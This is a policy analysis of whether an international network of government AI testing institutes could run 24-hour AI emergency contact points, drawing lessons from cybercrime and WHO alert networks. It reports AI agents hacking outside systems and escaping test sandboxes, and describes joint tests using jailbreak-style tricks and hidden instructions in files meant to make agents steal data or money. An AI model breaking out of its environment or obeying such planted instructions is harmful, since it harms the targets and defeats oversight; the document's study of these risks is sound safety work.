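# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a Host for AI Emergency Contact Points

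## The network of AI institutes and the idea of an emergency contact point

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of government offices that test and study advanced artificial intelligence. Its ten members, nine countries and the European Union, founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it a year later. The members compare their methods of testing AI models and publish advice on how to test them well. No government has yet given these offices the job of warning one another, at any hour, that an AI system is doing serious harm across a border, and whether they could do it is a separate question.

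An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, could be run by a company in one country and break into a ministry's systems in another during the night. The company might notice and tell its own government, but without an agreed emergency contact point, that government may not know whom to call. It could try the other country's embassy, its cybersecurity agency, its AI institute, or an official whom someone met at a conference. Any of these might work, but the agent would stay in the ministry's systems while officials found out which.

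Parts of this have already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, according to the Canadian Press in Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). AI models had also entered other outside systems without permission, including several government websites, according to a scientists' open letter described in UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* (2026). In November 2026, an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of lawmakers that the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities did not yet know who they were, the Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In this case, by contrast, the government under attack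 has every reason to call another country but does not know which one.

### Terms

Governments have no agreed terms for such events. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents when he briefed the Security Council in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Until one exists, discussions of these events have to rely on working definitions.

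An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or breaks a security boundary. This definition covers both an agent acting against its instructions and a criminal using an obedient model to attack someone, which is useful because victims often cannot tell the two apart at first. An AI emergency is an AI incident that is still unfolding, could cause severe harm and needs action within hours or days. Most incidents do not become emergencies. If an agent escapes its test environment and reaches an outside server, but its developer (the company that trained it) cuts the connection before any damage follows, the incident is a near miss, meaning an event that caused little or no harm but exposed a failure that could cause serious harm elsewhere. If the agent had already copied working passwords to machines that nobody can locate, it would be an emergency.

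A contact point is a named government office that other governments can reach at any hour and that must pass messages to people able to act on them. A switchboard can answer at night, but it is much harder to make sure that whoever answers can wake someone with the authority to disconnect a server or telephone a company's chief executive. An alert is a message from one contact point to others about an actual or suspected AI emergency. The definition includes suspected emergencies because a sender who waits until the cause is certain, as the British investigators of the November attack were still doing, will usually send the alert too late to help.

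### Alerts, incident reports and scientific exchange

Much of the public discussion in the autumn of 2026 conflated emergency alerting with incident reporting, a slower process meant for learning. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that countries share "serious failures and near misses even if no actual harm has occurred", as in international aviation, and that interested countries start with a pilot programme for sharing such information securely (The Independent Singapore, *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, 2026). Investigators need weeks to establish what went wrong, accuracy matters more than speed, and no one has to be on call overnight to receive the reports.

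On 13 October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). An alert could hardly go into a public registry during the emergency, since it might describe a weakness that thousands of organisations had not yet repaired.

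At the same Security Council meeting, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a proposal that came closer to alerting. As Xinhua reported, he asked for "accurate and rapid systems" for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share emerging threats. Accuracy and speed conflict, and a contact point has to choose speed. It will sometimes pass on reports that turn out to be wrong, so it needs a way to mark how sure the sender is and to withdraw messages.

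National law can require faster reporting than is needed for learning from incidents. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But under such a duty, organisations report to their own authorities, which leaves open whether and how one government tells another.

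Scientific exchange, which is what the Network does now, is slower still. Its members discussed good practice in testing at a meeting in December 2025, published a list of points of agreement in February 2026 and completed a guidance document in July. Seven months is quick for ten governments to agree on a technical text, but it does not show how they would perform if they had to act overnight.

### The Network since 2024

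The idea of a network dates from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" to advance the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the network's founding members that November. Kenya was a founding member although it had not signed.

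The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's launch in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the US institute became the first chair. The fact sheet for the launch is *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency to which the US institute belongs. The agenda covered the risks of synthetic content (machine-made images, sound and text that may pass for real), the testing of large general-purpose models, and risk assessment. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, and the members presented the results of their first joint test. When the event opened, the members still had to discuss the network's governance, structure and frequency of meetings.

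In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the network's change of name. The new name dropped "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year, and added "measurement, evaluation and science". In its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the UK government said the network would "re-double" its focus on the science of measurement. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator.

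The list that came out of San Diego appeared in February 2026, and the AI Security Institute, the British member, describes it in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). The members agreed, among other things, that an evaluation needs a clear objective, that others should in principle be able to repeat it, and that its main findings should be clear to non-specialists. They left five questions open. One was what evaluators should share and what they should withhold, given that openness about methods can help someone else reproduce a dangerous capability. That question matters for any later exchange of warnings. Canada's institute later argued for as much transparency as possible, except for sensitive details such as data on chemical, biological or cyber weapons, which an alert might have to contain.

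The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network still had its ten founding members and the name from San Diego. The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside organisations that test models with ready-made question sets and mark the answers with software. It does not cover how to interpret the results. It also omits tests of agents, because these raise further problems such as how to configure the sandbox, the sealed environment in which an agent runs during a test.

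In some of the incidents that prompted the scientists' October letter, models had escaped from poorly secured test environments and broken into other people's systems. The Network's first agreed text does not cover that subject, which is an awkward gap when judging emergencies. After Seoul, the members planned to address it in further guidance, with particular attention to what agents can do.

### Ten members of different kinds

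The network's ten members are the United Kingdom, France and the European Union from Europe; Canada and the United States from North America; Kenya from Africa; and Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia from Asia and the Pacific. Counts vary slightly between sources. Time correctly reported nine nations and the European Commission at the launch, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists ten countries, including the European Union. The figure of eleven refers to the signatories in Seoul.

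The network's founders wrote of "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", and its members do differ in kind. The British member is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the description on its website beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The American member is part of a standards agency, and the commerce secretary has charged it with writing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The European Union takes part through the European Commission, which set up an AI office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council noted in 2024. The Commission also enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. France has a national institute for AI evaluation and security.

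The institutes also differ in size. The Associated Press put the American institute's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

So one message to all ten members would reach very different kinds of organisation. A research organisation can say whether a model is capable of what the sender fears, but it may have no power to make a company act. A regulator has that power, so a developer, or a government protective of its developers, may hesitate to tell it about an ongoing failure.

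The network also has no shared contact desk. Neither the 2024 mission statement nor the announcements from San Diego and Seoul mention a permanent secretariat, a duty officer or an out-of-hours telephone number. The members do have a coordinator, a role the British government described as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. Writing in February about its role "in 2026", the UK institute promised to turn what the members had learned into more detailed guidance. This is closer to editing than to handling emergency calls. British staff might be able to take on more, since somebody already arranges the meetings and keeps the addresses, but keeping people on call would cost far more than maintaining an address list.

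### What the founders wrote about incidents

A supporter of contact points could build on one phrase in the Seoul statement. The signatories said they "may" take steps that include "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents", as well as sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), issued six months later, does not mention incidents, emergencies or alerts. In it, the members called the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" and set four priorities: sharing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, working towards common practice in testing, developing shared approaches to reading test results, and helping countries in all regions to take part.

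On a generous reading, contact points would extend the original purpose without contradicting it. In the same document, the members affirmed the Seoul statement, said they were building on it, and called the four priorities "a first step". They also described their institutes as bodies that suggest solutions to risks "in order to minimize harm", and an emergency warning would surely serve that aim.

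The generous reading rests on only a few words, though, and "monitoring" can mean compiling a table of last year's accidents. Everything the members have done since (the new name, the February list and the July guidance) has moved towards measurement and away from events. In February 2026, NIST described the American institute's aims in the Network as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", which have little to do with mutual warning. The fairest conclusion is that the founding texts do not forbid an alerting role but give no reason to expect one. It is also unclear how far such texts bind anyone.

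Governments that wanted faster warning in the autumn of 2026 mostly looked outside the network. On 20 October, the G7's digital ministers discussed how to ensure rapid reporting and response after cyberattacks involving advanced AI, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026). Canada's AI minister was promoting a "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release, and the president of the European Commission spoke of working with Canada and others on early warnings. American officials announced plans for an incident line with China, which *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses. According to Downing Street, Burnham offered the UK institute's expertise to other countries as a British initiative.

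The most telling case is the AI security partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October. Both are founding members of the Network, and Britain coordinates it. Yet for sensitive reporting they chose "appropriate Five Eyes channels", those of the intelligence alliance they share with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and the text reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) does not mention the Network. The Five Eyes channels already exist and carry secrets, but they reach only four of the Network's ten members. The G7, even with the European Union included, leaves out Australia, Kenya, Korea and Singapore. Neither group includes Kenya or Singapore, so the Network's wider membership would be useful if an AI agent broke into a server in either country.

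## What existing round-the-clock contact networks show is required

Governments already run round-the-clock contact points for other kinds of emergencies. In 1998 the G7 (then the G8, with Russia) set up a network for police and prosecutors to pursue computer crime across borders, and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime later made the same arrangement a treaty duty. Health ministries warn the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks through National Focal Points, and the United Nations keeps a directory of officials whom other governments can call about threats to information security. Members of these networks face much the same problem as AI contact points would. An official in one government must reach someone in another who can act in time, even if the two don't know each other.

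### The four networks

In December 1997, the justice and interior ministers of the G8 called for each country to name a contact the others could reach at any hour about computer crime. Dougherty describes the resulting network in *G7 24/7 Cybercrime Network*, a set of slides from the US Justice Department. A detective who needs data from a company abroad calls their own country's contact point, which calls its counterpart in the other country if the case warrants it. The counterpart tries to get the internet provider to preserve the data before anyone deletes them. The detective usually gets the data later through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state obtains evidence from another. Some requests are more urgent because someone's life is in danger.

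The G7 network rests on its members' promise of "best efforts", not on a treaty. Its founders deliberately wrote few rules because they thought rules would hinder cooperation. A country can join if its contact point is available day and night, has basic English and technical skills, and knows its own country's laws. Members do not have to reply within a fixed time. The US Justice Department manages the network, which had 101 members by October 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024). Some members evidently struggle to keep a line open, because Dougherty describes a policy of giving them mentors so that they can stay in the network. The network's response times, if anyone records them, do not seem to be public.

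The Budapest Convention, which came into force in 2004, copied this model and made it compulsory. Under Article 35, each party must have a contact point available day and night to give "immediate assistance" in investigations that involve computer data. The contact point must carry out the work itself or be able to get the responsible office to do it quickly, and the government must supply trained and equipped staff. Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024), from the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, notes that governments are free to choose where to put the contact point. They mostly choose the police. By November 2025, 81 parties had contact points, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025). Some had more than one, and in total 68 were in the police, 19 in prosecution services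 and only three in cybersecurity agencies.

The usual message in this network is also a request to preserve data. The convention requires the request to state who is asking, what offence they are investigating, which data they want, where the data are, why preservation is necessary, and that a formal request for the data will follow. The country that receives it must take "all appropriate measures" to preserve the data for at least 60 days. It can refuse if the offence is political or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Some countries hand over data only if the act is also a crime under their own law. They may reserve the right to refuse preservation when they expect a case to fail that test, except for offences that the convention defines. The articles on contact points and preservation set no deadline in hours. They use words such as "immediate"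 and "expedited", which each government interprets for itself. Twice a year, the secretariat of the committee that oversees the convention sends every contact point a test message, or ping, to see who answers.

WHO's network carries warnings, while the police networks mostly carry requests for help. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, require each state to have a National Focal Point that WHO can reach at all times. It is usually an office in the health ministry or the national public health institute. Once a state judges an event to be a possible international emergency, it has 24 hours to notify WHO. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source and asks the state about it, the state has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request. The focal points deal mainly with WHO and not with each other, so a warning reaches other countries through a central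 office. WHO's regional offices test the focal points with exercises such as Crystal, in the Western Pacific, in which the focal points handle an invented outbreak.

The UN directory is the youngest of the four and has the fewest requirements for its members. It is one of eight confidence-building measures that states developed between 2022 and 2024, according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*. These voluntary measures are meant to keep misunderstandings between governments from turning into conflict. States can list both technical and diplomatic contacts, which is useful because an engineer can help stop an attack but cannot assure a foreign ministry that it was not deliberate. Digital Watch reported that the directory covered 116 countries and nearly 300 contacts after a ping test in December 2024. Governments were also discussing standard templates, but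 the chair of the talks stressed that these should be voluntary, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*. States therefore have no required form to use and no binding deadline for a reply. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) records that states agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent UN mechanism for discussing cybersecurity. This should allow the directory to outlast the temporary working group that created it.

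### How quickly contact points answer

The best figures come from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation under which states negotiated the Budapest Convention. It published the results of two ping tests in its 2023 and 2024 reports, both titled *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points*. In each test, 68 countries eventually replied.

| Time since the test message | Countries that had replied, 7 June 2023 | Countries that had replied, 19 February 2024 |
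|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 35 | 32 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 38 |
| 12 hours | 59 | 60 |
| 24 hours | 61 | 62 |
| All 68 replies in | within 6 days | within 30 hours |

The organisers were pleased that about nine in ten countries replied within a day. That may be fast enough for preserving evidence, but it is too slow for dealing with an AI agent that is still copying itself between servers. The share that replied within an hour is more relevant, and it was 62% in 2023 and 56% in 2024. If one member of the AI institutes' Network alerted the other nine, and they responded at the Budapest network's 2024 rate, about five would reply within an hour. The Network's members are mostly rich countries and might do better, but their contact network would be new, whereas the Budapest network was almost twenty years old when it produced these figures.

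The tests were also fairly easy. Both were on weekdays, a Wednesday and a Monday, so they cannot show how many countries would answer on a Sunday night, though time zones mean that the message must have reached some of them outside office hours. A reply to a ping proves only that somebody read the message, not that they could have acted on a real alert.

In the June 2023 test, three countries took longer than two days to reply, and one of those took longer than three, according to slides the Council of Europe presented three weeks later. The slides conclude that all parties have contact points "but not all are equally active". The published summary of the network's October 2024 meeting understates the delays by giving the 30-hour result as the outcome of the test.

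Tests also show which contact details are out of date. In the February 2024 test, the Council of Europe obtained new details for Sweden, Lithuania, Poland and Ghana, and six other countries, including France and Norway, reported changes. That is ten countries out of 68, in a directory that the secretariat reissues several times a year. A list of AI contacts drawn up at a conference and never updated would probably go out of date faster.

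An older survey shows what can go wrong in a contact network before regular testing begins. The Council of Europe's *The functioning of 24/7 points of contact for cybercrime* (2009) draws on questionnaire answers from 14 contact points about their staff, hours and powers. Emails to several addresses in the directory bounced, and some officials used personal webmail accounts. One country's office did not know that its government had named it as the contact point when ratifying the convention.

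Most of the offices considered themselves available around the clock, but their arrangements for nights and weekends differed. The United States had a lawyer on duty at all times, and Norway had a staffed desk that would call in a specialist. Spain answered that email requests "are received at any time of the day", which does not show that anyone reads them at night. Planners of AI contact points should therefore ask who will be awake, not only whether the office is available.

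Staffing explains some of these differences. In 2009, Bulgaria, Italy and Spain each understood the contact point to be two or three particular people, while France listed an office of 55 and the Netherlands one of 30. Named individuals build trust with their foreign colleagues, but the contact can be lost when one of them changes jobs. Large offices can keep someone on duty, but countries that listed only an anonymous institution seemed to participate much less in the network. The paper recommended a sensible compromise, a specialised office in which a few people are known by name. In 2024, the Council of Europe official who runs the network's secretariat gave members similar advice, telling them to appoint dedicated staff and give them backup.

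### From answering to acting

A contact point that answers in five minutes can still be useless if its staff need permission to act. The Council of Europe found in 2009 that police in Italy, the Netherlands and Germany needed a prosecutor or judge to approve even the temporary preservation of data. In some countries, a phone call or simple email could not start the process because the contact point needed a formal request that would satisfy a prosecutor. There are good reasons for these safeguards, but an AI contact point would face the same kind of obstacle if its duty officer had to clear every outgoing message with lawyers available only during office hours.

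WHO's focal points have had a similar problem. After the first year of Covid-19, a committee of outside experts reviewed the Regulations for WHO and concluded that focal points in many countries lacked authority and resources. They could be reached, but they often sat too low in the government to collect information from other ministries or get a notification approved quickly. In 2024, states adopted amendments that add, alongside the focal point, a national authority responsible for seeing that the country carries out the Regulations.

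People within a country also need to know that its contact point exists. In a survey for a 2023 report, a third of EU law enforcement officers said their departments had sent requests for data through the Budapest network, but 40% did not know whether they had, according to Eurojust. The first person to notice an AI emergency will rarely work at the contact point. It may be a hospital's IT manager or an engineer at an AI developer, and if they have never heard of the contact point, it will have nothing to send abroad.

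Experience with companies is more encouraging. A second protocol to the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2022, lets a contact point ask its counterpart for immediate help in obtaining data from a service provider in an emergency, without first going through mutual legal assistance. TikTok, for example, told the network's 2024 meeting that it keeps a separate emergency team on duty day and night for law enforcement. AI contact points would need the same link to developers, since in many emergencies only the developer can switch the model off.

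### What a treaty duty changes

The Budapest and WHO networks rest on treaties, while the G7 and UN networks are voluntary. The clearest effect of a legal duty is on coverage among the countries that accept it. Every country that joins the Budapest Convention must have a contact point. In December 2008, 22 of the 23 parties had one, and by June 2023 all 68 did. But governments that will not accept a treaty may still be willing to provide a contact, and both voluntary networks are larger than the Budapest network. The G7 network had 101 members and the UN directory 116 countries, against 81 parties with contact points under the Budapest Convention.

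A duty to act also gives the caller more assurance of help. In the G7 network, a contact point that receives a request need only do its best, subject to its laws, technical means and resources, whereas one under the Budapest Convention must act unless one of the few grounds for refusal applies. Some countries then gave their contact points the domestic legal powers to meet this duty. Romania, for instance, passed a law in 2003 that set up a round-the-clock service in the prosecutor's office and empowered it to order that data be preserved for a foreign authority.

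The published figures don't show whether a duty makes anyone answer faster. Even if the G7 network published its response times, comparing them with the Budapest network's would mean little, because many of the same people serve both. In 2009, the Council of Europe and the G8 were merging their directories. Portugal uses one police office for the Budapest, G7 and Interpol networks, according to the Council of Europe's *2023 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2023), and the 2024 meeting recommended that other countries consider doing the same.

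A duty does not guarantee money either. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention depends on voluntary contributions, and in June 2026 it noted that the project paying for much of its work would run out of funds by January 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). The committee needs these contributions despite having a binding treaty, more than 80 parties and a twenty-year record, so the Network's coordinator should not expect a treaty to solve its budget problem.

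A legal duty to report also does not make governments candid. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, which it had learned of the day before from a public statement by the city's health commission. Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, according to WHO's timeline. The International Health Regulations allow 24 hours for a reply or an acknowledgement, so this looks late, and WHO should not have had to ask. The separate 24-hour limit for notifying WHO begins only when the state has assessed the event, so a reluctant government can postpone the deadline by postponing the assessment. A treaty on AI alerts would have the same weakness if its deadline depended on when the sender assessed the event.

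A legal duty seems to matter most for what happens after someone answers the phone. Answering it depends on staff, correct numbers and practice, which governments can arrange without a treaty. The G7 network, for example, was already running when the drafters of the Budapest Convention wrote its model into law. The Network could also start without a treaty, whatever legal instrument its members later choose.

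### The checklist

Eight requirements follow from this experience. The record above supports the need for a reachable duty officer and for the authority to pass information upward and abroad. The others need more explanation.

A duty officer has to know that a caller is genuine, because a forged alert could do damage if it persuaded a government to shut down a working system. Criminals already take over police email accounts and use them to send false requests for data. The company Kodex runs a portal that checks the identity of law enforcement agencies on behalf of other companies. The portal is reliable, but registration is slow, and Ghana's representative said in 2024 that it had taken a few months. Parties to the Budapest Convention still regard the problem as unsolved, since in June 2026 their committee was considering a new project on verifying requests. AI contact points would have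 to exchange credentials well before an emergency.

Contact points also need a secure channel and a fallback. In 2009, some police contact points had secure systems but did not necessarily use them to talk to one another, presumably because ordinary email was easier. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) describes a members-only platform that now holds the directory. AI alerts need more protection than that, because they may describe an unrepaired weakness. The fallback can be as simple as a telephone number on paper, but it should not depend on the same computers, because an attack might have disabled them or the attacker might be reading the messages.

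A standard message format saves the recipient from having to write back for missing facts. The G7 network has a checklist for its requests, and the Budapest network has templates. For AI, the sender would at least have to name the system involved, describe what it is doing and where, state how sure they are, and ask for something specific. The time limit should apply to the acknowledgement rather than a full answer, as with WHO's questions to governments. One hour would be a reasonable start. Many of the Budapest contact points would miss it, but the sender would still know when to give up on the first number and try another.

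The duty officer need not be an expert, as long as an expert will answer when called. At Estonia's contact point, officers who already handle Interpol and Europol messages around the clock take the requests, and they call on the cybercrime unit only when a case requires it. Estonian officials told the network's 2023 meeting that round-the-clock coverage had added no cost. This is probably the cheapest model, but it depends on already having a staffed desk.

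Drills matter more for AI contact points than for police ones, which get practice from their ordinary work. Hungary's police contact point handles about 100 requests a year, the Czech one received 50 and sent over 400 in 2022, and the American one received more than 100 in the first two months of 2014. An AI contact point might go half a year without a real alert, and by then the trained person may have left. Pings would show whether the phone numbers still work, but only a simulated emergency would show whether the duty officer can reach a minister or a developer.

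The table below applies the eight requirements to the Network as its public documents described it up to the autumn of 2026. "Absent" means that the item is missing from a published text that would have to contain it. "Not found" means that the public record does not mention the item, but it could exist privately, for example as a list of mobile numbers that the directors share.

| Requirement | How failure would show | The Network |
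|---|---|---|
| Reachable duty officer | A test call on a Sunday night goes unanswered or ends at a switchboard | Not found |
| Authority to pass information upward and abroad | The duty officer waits for a signature before telling a minister or a foreign counterpart | Absent |
| Verified identity | Staff spend the first hour checking whether the alert is real, or act on a forged one | Not found |
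| Secure channel and fallback | Details of an unrepaired weakness travel by ordinary email, or contact ends when the email system does | Not found |
| Standard message | The first reply is a list of questions that the sender could have answered at once | Not found |
| Time limit for acknowledgement | The sender hears nothing and does not know when to try another route | Not found |
| Technical help on call | The alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody can assess it until Monday | Experts found; on-call rota not found |
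| Regular drills | Emails bounce, or an office learns of its role during an emergency | Joint tests of models found; alert drills not found |

The one requirement marked "absent", a mandate, is the most serious gap. Passing on warnings is not among the four priorities in the Network's 2024 mission statement. A national government could still authorise its own institute to send alerts, but an institute that received one would have no shared rule for what to do with it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has proposed that governments expand the Network's mandate to give it a formal role in AI crises and let it host rapid-response teams of technical experts. It considers the Network the most viable home for such teams because the institutes already do research together and have agreements with developers. This is an argument about the Network's potential, and Chatham House would have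 little reason to propose expanding the mandate if it already covered this role.

Most of the "not found" entries would be easy to settle. As coordinator, the UK institute could ask the other nine members for a night-time number, call each of them without warning one weekend and publish how many answered. It wouldn't need a treaty to do this, and the results would be better evidence of the Network's readiness than another statement of intent.

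Most members also have some experience with round-the-clock contact points. The Council of Europe's 2009 list of contact points for computer crime included Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which is every member of today's Network except Kenya and the European Union. In 2025, the Council of Europe was planning to help Kenya set one up. But these contact points belong to police forces and prosecutors, so an AI institute that wanted to do the same job would have to use their night desks or set up its own.

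## What the institutes bring: expertise, joint testing and working ties

A police night desk can pass on an alert about an AI agent, but few of its officers could judge whether the alert was plausible. If a ministry abroad reports that an agent has moved through its network in an afternoon, then before anyone disconnects a server or wakes a chief executive, someone must judge whether any current model could do that, which ones could, and what the agent would probably try next. The institutes employ people who work on such questions every day. In spring 2026, for example, the UK institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours (The Indian Express, May 2026).

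The main argument for involving the institutes in AI emergencies is that the people who test advanced models are probably better placed than anyone else in government to judge an alert about one. The argument is sound, but it applies only to judging alerts, and some proposals for the Network go well beyond that.

### Proposals for a crisis role

Just before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, a think tank called The Future Society argued that the Network could provide a "rapid international response mechanism" for AI failures and breaches. Its article *Safer together*, published on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), said that members would need protocols for sharing data, evaluating systems jointly and communicating in an emergency. Some institutes might specialise in incident response and others in testing. The Future Society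 also saw a danger in specialisation, because an institute that relied on a partner for something critical would be in trouble if their governments fell out.

The article gives few details of how the mechanism would work. The Future Society proposed a secretariat for the Network with eleven tasks, from aligning research agendas to raising money, but receiving and passing on warnings was not one of them. Chatham House's proposal for rapid-response teams is more specific.

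Two other think tanks advised the members that autumn and had different priorities. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in Washington, warned in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the members could not cooperate on everything and should do a few projects well. It wanted them to start with a research agenda, move on to a common approach to testing, and meet perhaps every six months. CSIS also listed nine functions that the institutes performed or planned to perform, and emergency response was not among them. The closest was investigating breaches of domestic rules, which only the European Union's office would do.

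Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) came closer to discussing alerts in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They recommended work on standards, information sharing and evaluations. They suggested that the institutes exchange their definitions of an AI incident, which they considered low-risk. They also suggested secure protocols for sharing technical details, comparable to those that national financial crime offices use to exchange information.

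IAPS expected resistance to wider sharing. Companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if the results went to nine others, and governments might not want to share results that touched on national security. IAPS therefore proposed that methods for testing the most sensitive capabilities might be shared only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. Companies and governments would be similarly reluctant to share many alerts.

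Someone setting up contact points could use the definitions and the secure protocols, but neither CSIS nor IAPS asked for an emergency line. Both wanted the Network to build shared methods first, and the members have mostly done so.

### The three joint tests

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned for joint testing exercises and for members to share the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises the Network had published by October 2026. These exercises are the best public evidence of how well the institutes work together.

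The first was a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, between October and November 2024. They used school maths problems, a reading test that included unanswerable questions, and questions in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results in *A Pilot Testing Exercise* on 20 November, so the work took seven weeks at most.

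On the maths problems, the three institutes initially got scores that differed by more than five percentage points, although they had tested the same model on the same questions. Their technical staff, who met every week, exchanged code and logs and found that their software extracted answers in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%. On the reading test, the US institute scored the model almost ten points higher than the British institute did, mainly because it had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions.

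The same thing could happen in an emergency, with worse consequences. One institute might tell its minister that a model cannot break into a certain kind of system while another tells its own minister that it can, and the only difference might be that the second team tried harder. Institutes that have already agreed on their settings are less likely to contradict each other this way. The pilot also shows that they can resolve such a disagreement by exchanging logs, but not that they could do so in a day.

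One part of the second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, tested whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English. Britain led another part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singaporean institute tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts. Some prompts asked for private information or help with crimes, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third AI model marked the answers, and human annotators from the institutes checked them.

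The safeguards were usually a little weaker than in English, and weakest against the tricks. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning but then supplied part of the harmful instructions. Adan and colleagues report that the AI marker disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages.

The Network published its first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), on 10 February 2025, less than twelve weeks after the pilot results, and the full report in June. The range of languages is an advantage for contact points. If an AI agent sent fraudulent messages to Kenyan hospital staff, investigators elsewhere might need someone who could read Kiswahili and understand how models behave in it.

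The third exercise is the most relevant because it tested agents. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two parts. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. The Network published the results on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), about five months after the first account of the second exercise.

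For the first part, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases and the smaller one in about 23%. The failures include both dangerous behavior and incompetence, such as refusing a harmless task or using tools badly.

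Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and they disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, usually by being too lenient. An institute running a contact point might want to let a model sort incoming logs overnight. At the 2025 error rates, the model would misjudge at least one case in seven, more often by missing a danger than by raising a false alarm. Newer models may well do better, but someone would have to check that before relying on them.

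In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open-source models on 119 hacking puzzles. Drawing on the pilot, each institute first ran the same baseline to make sure their set-ups agreed, then changed settings such as the agent's instructions, its tools or the amount of text it could process. Most of these changes had little effect on the success rate, but the choice of puzzle set had a large effect. The Canadian, Kenyan and Korean institutes helped with the analysis, which included reading records of the agents' actions for signs that an agent was repeating itself, giving up or inventing facts. The exercise used software from the US institute for one set of puzzles, although that institute did not take part.

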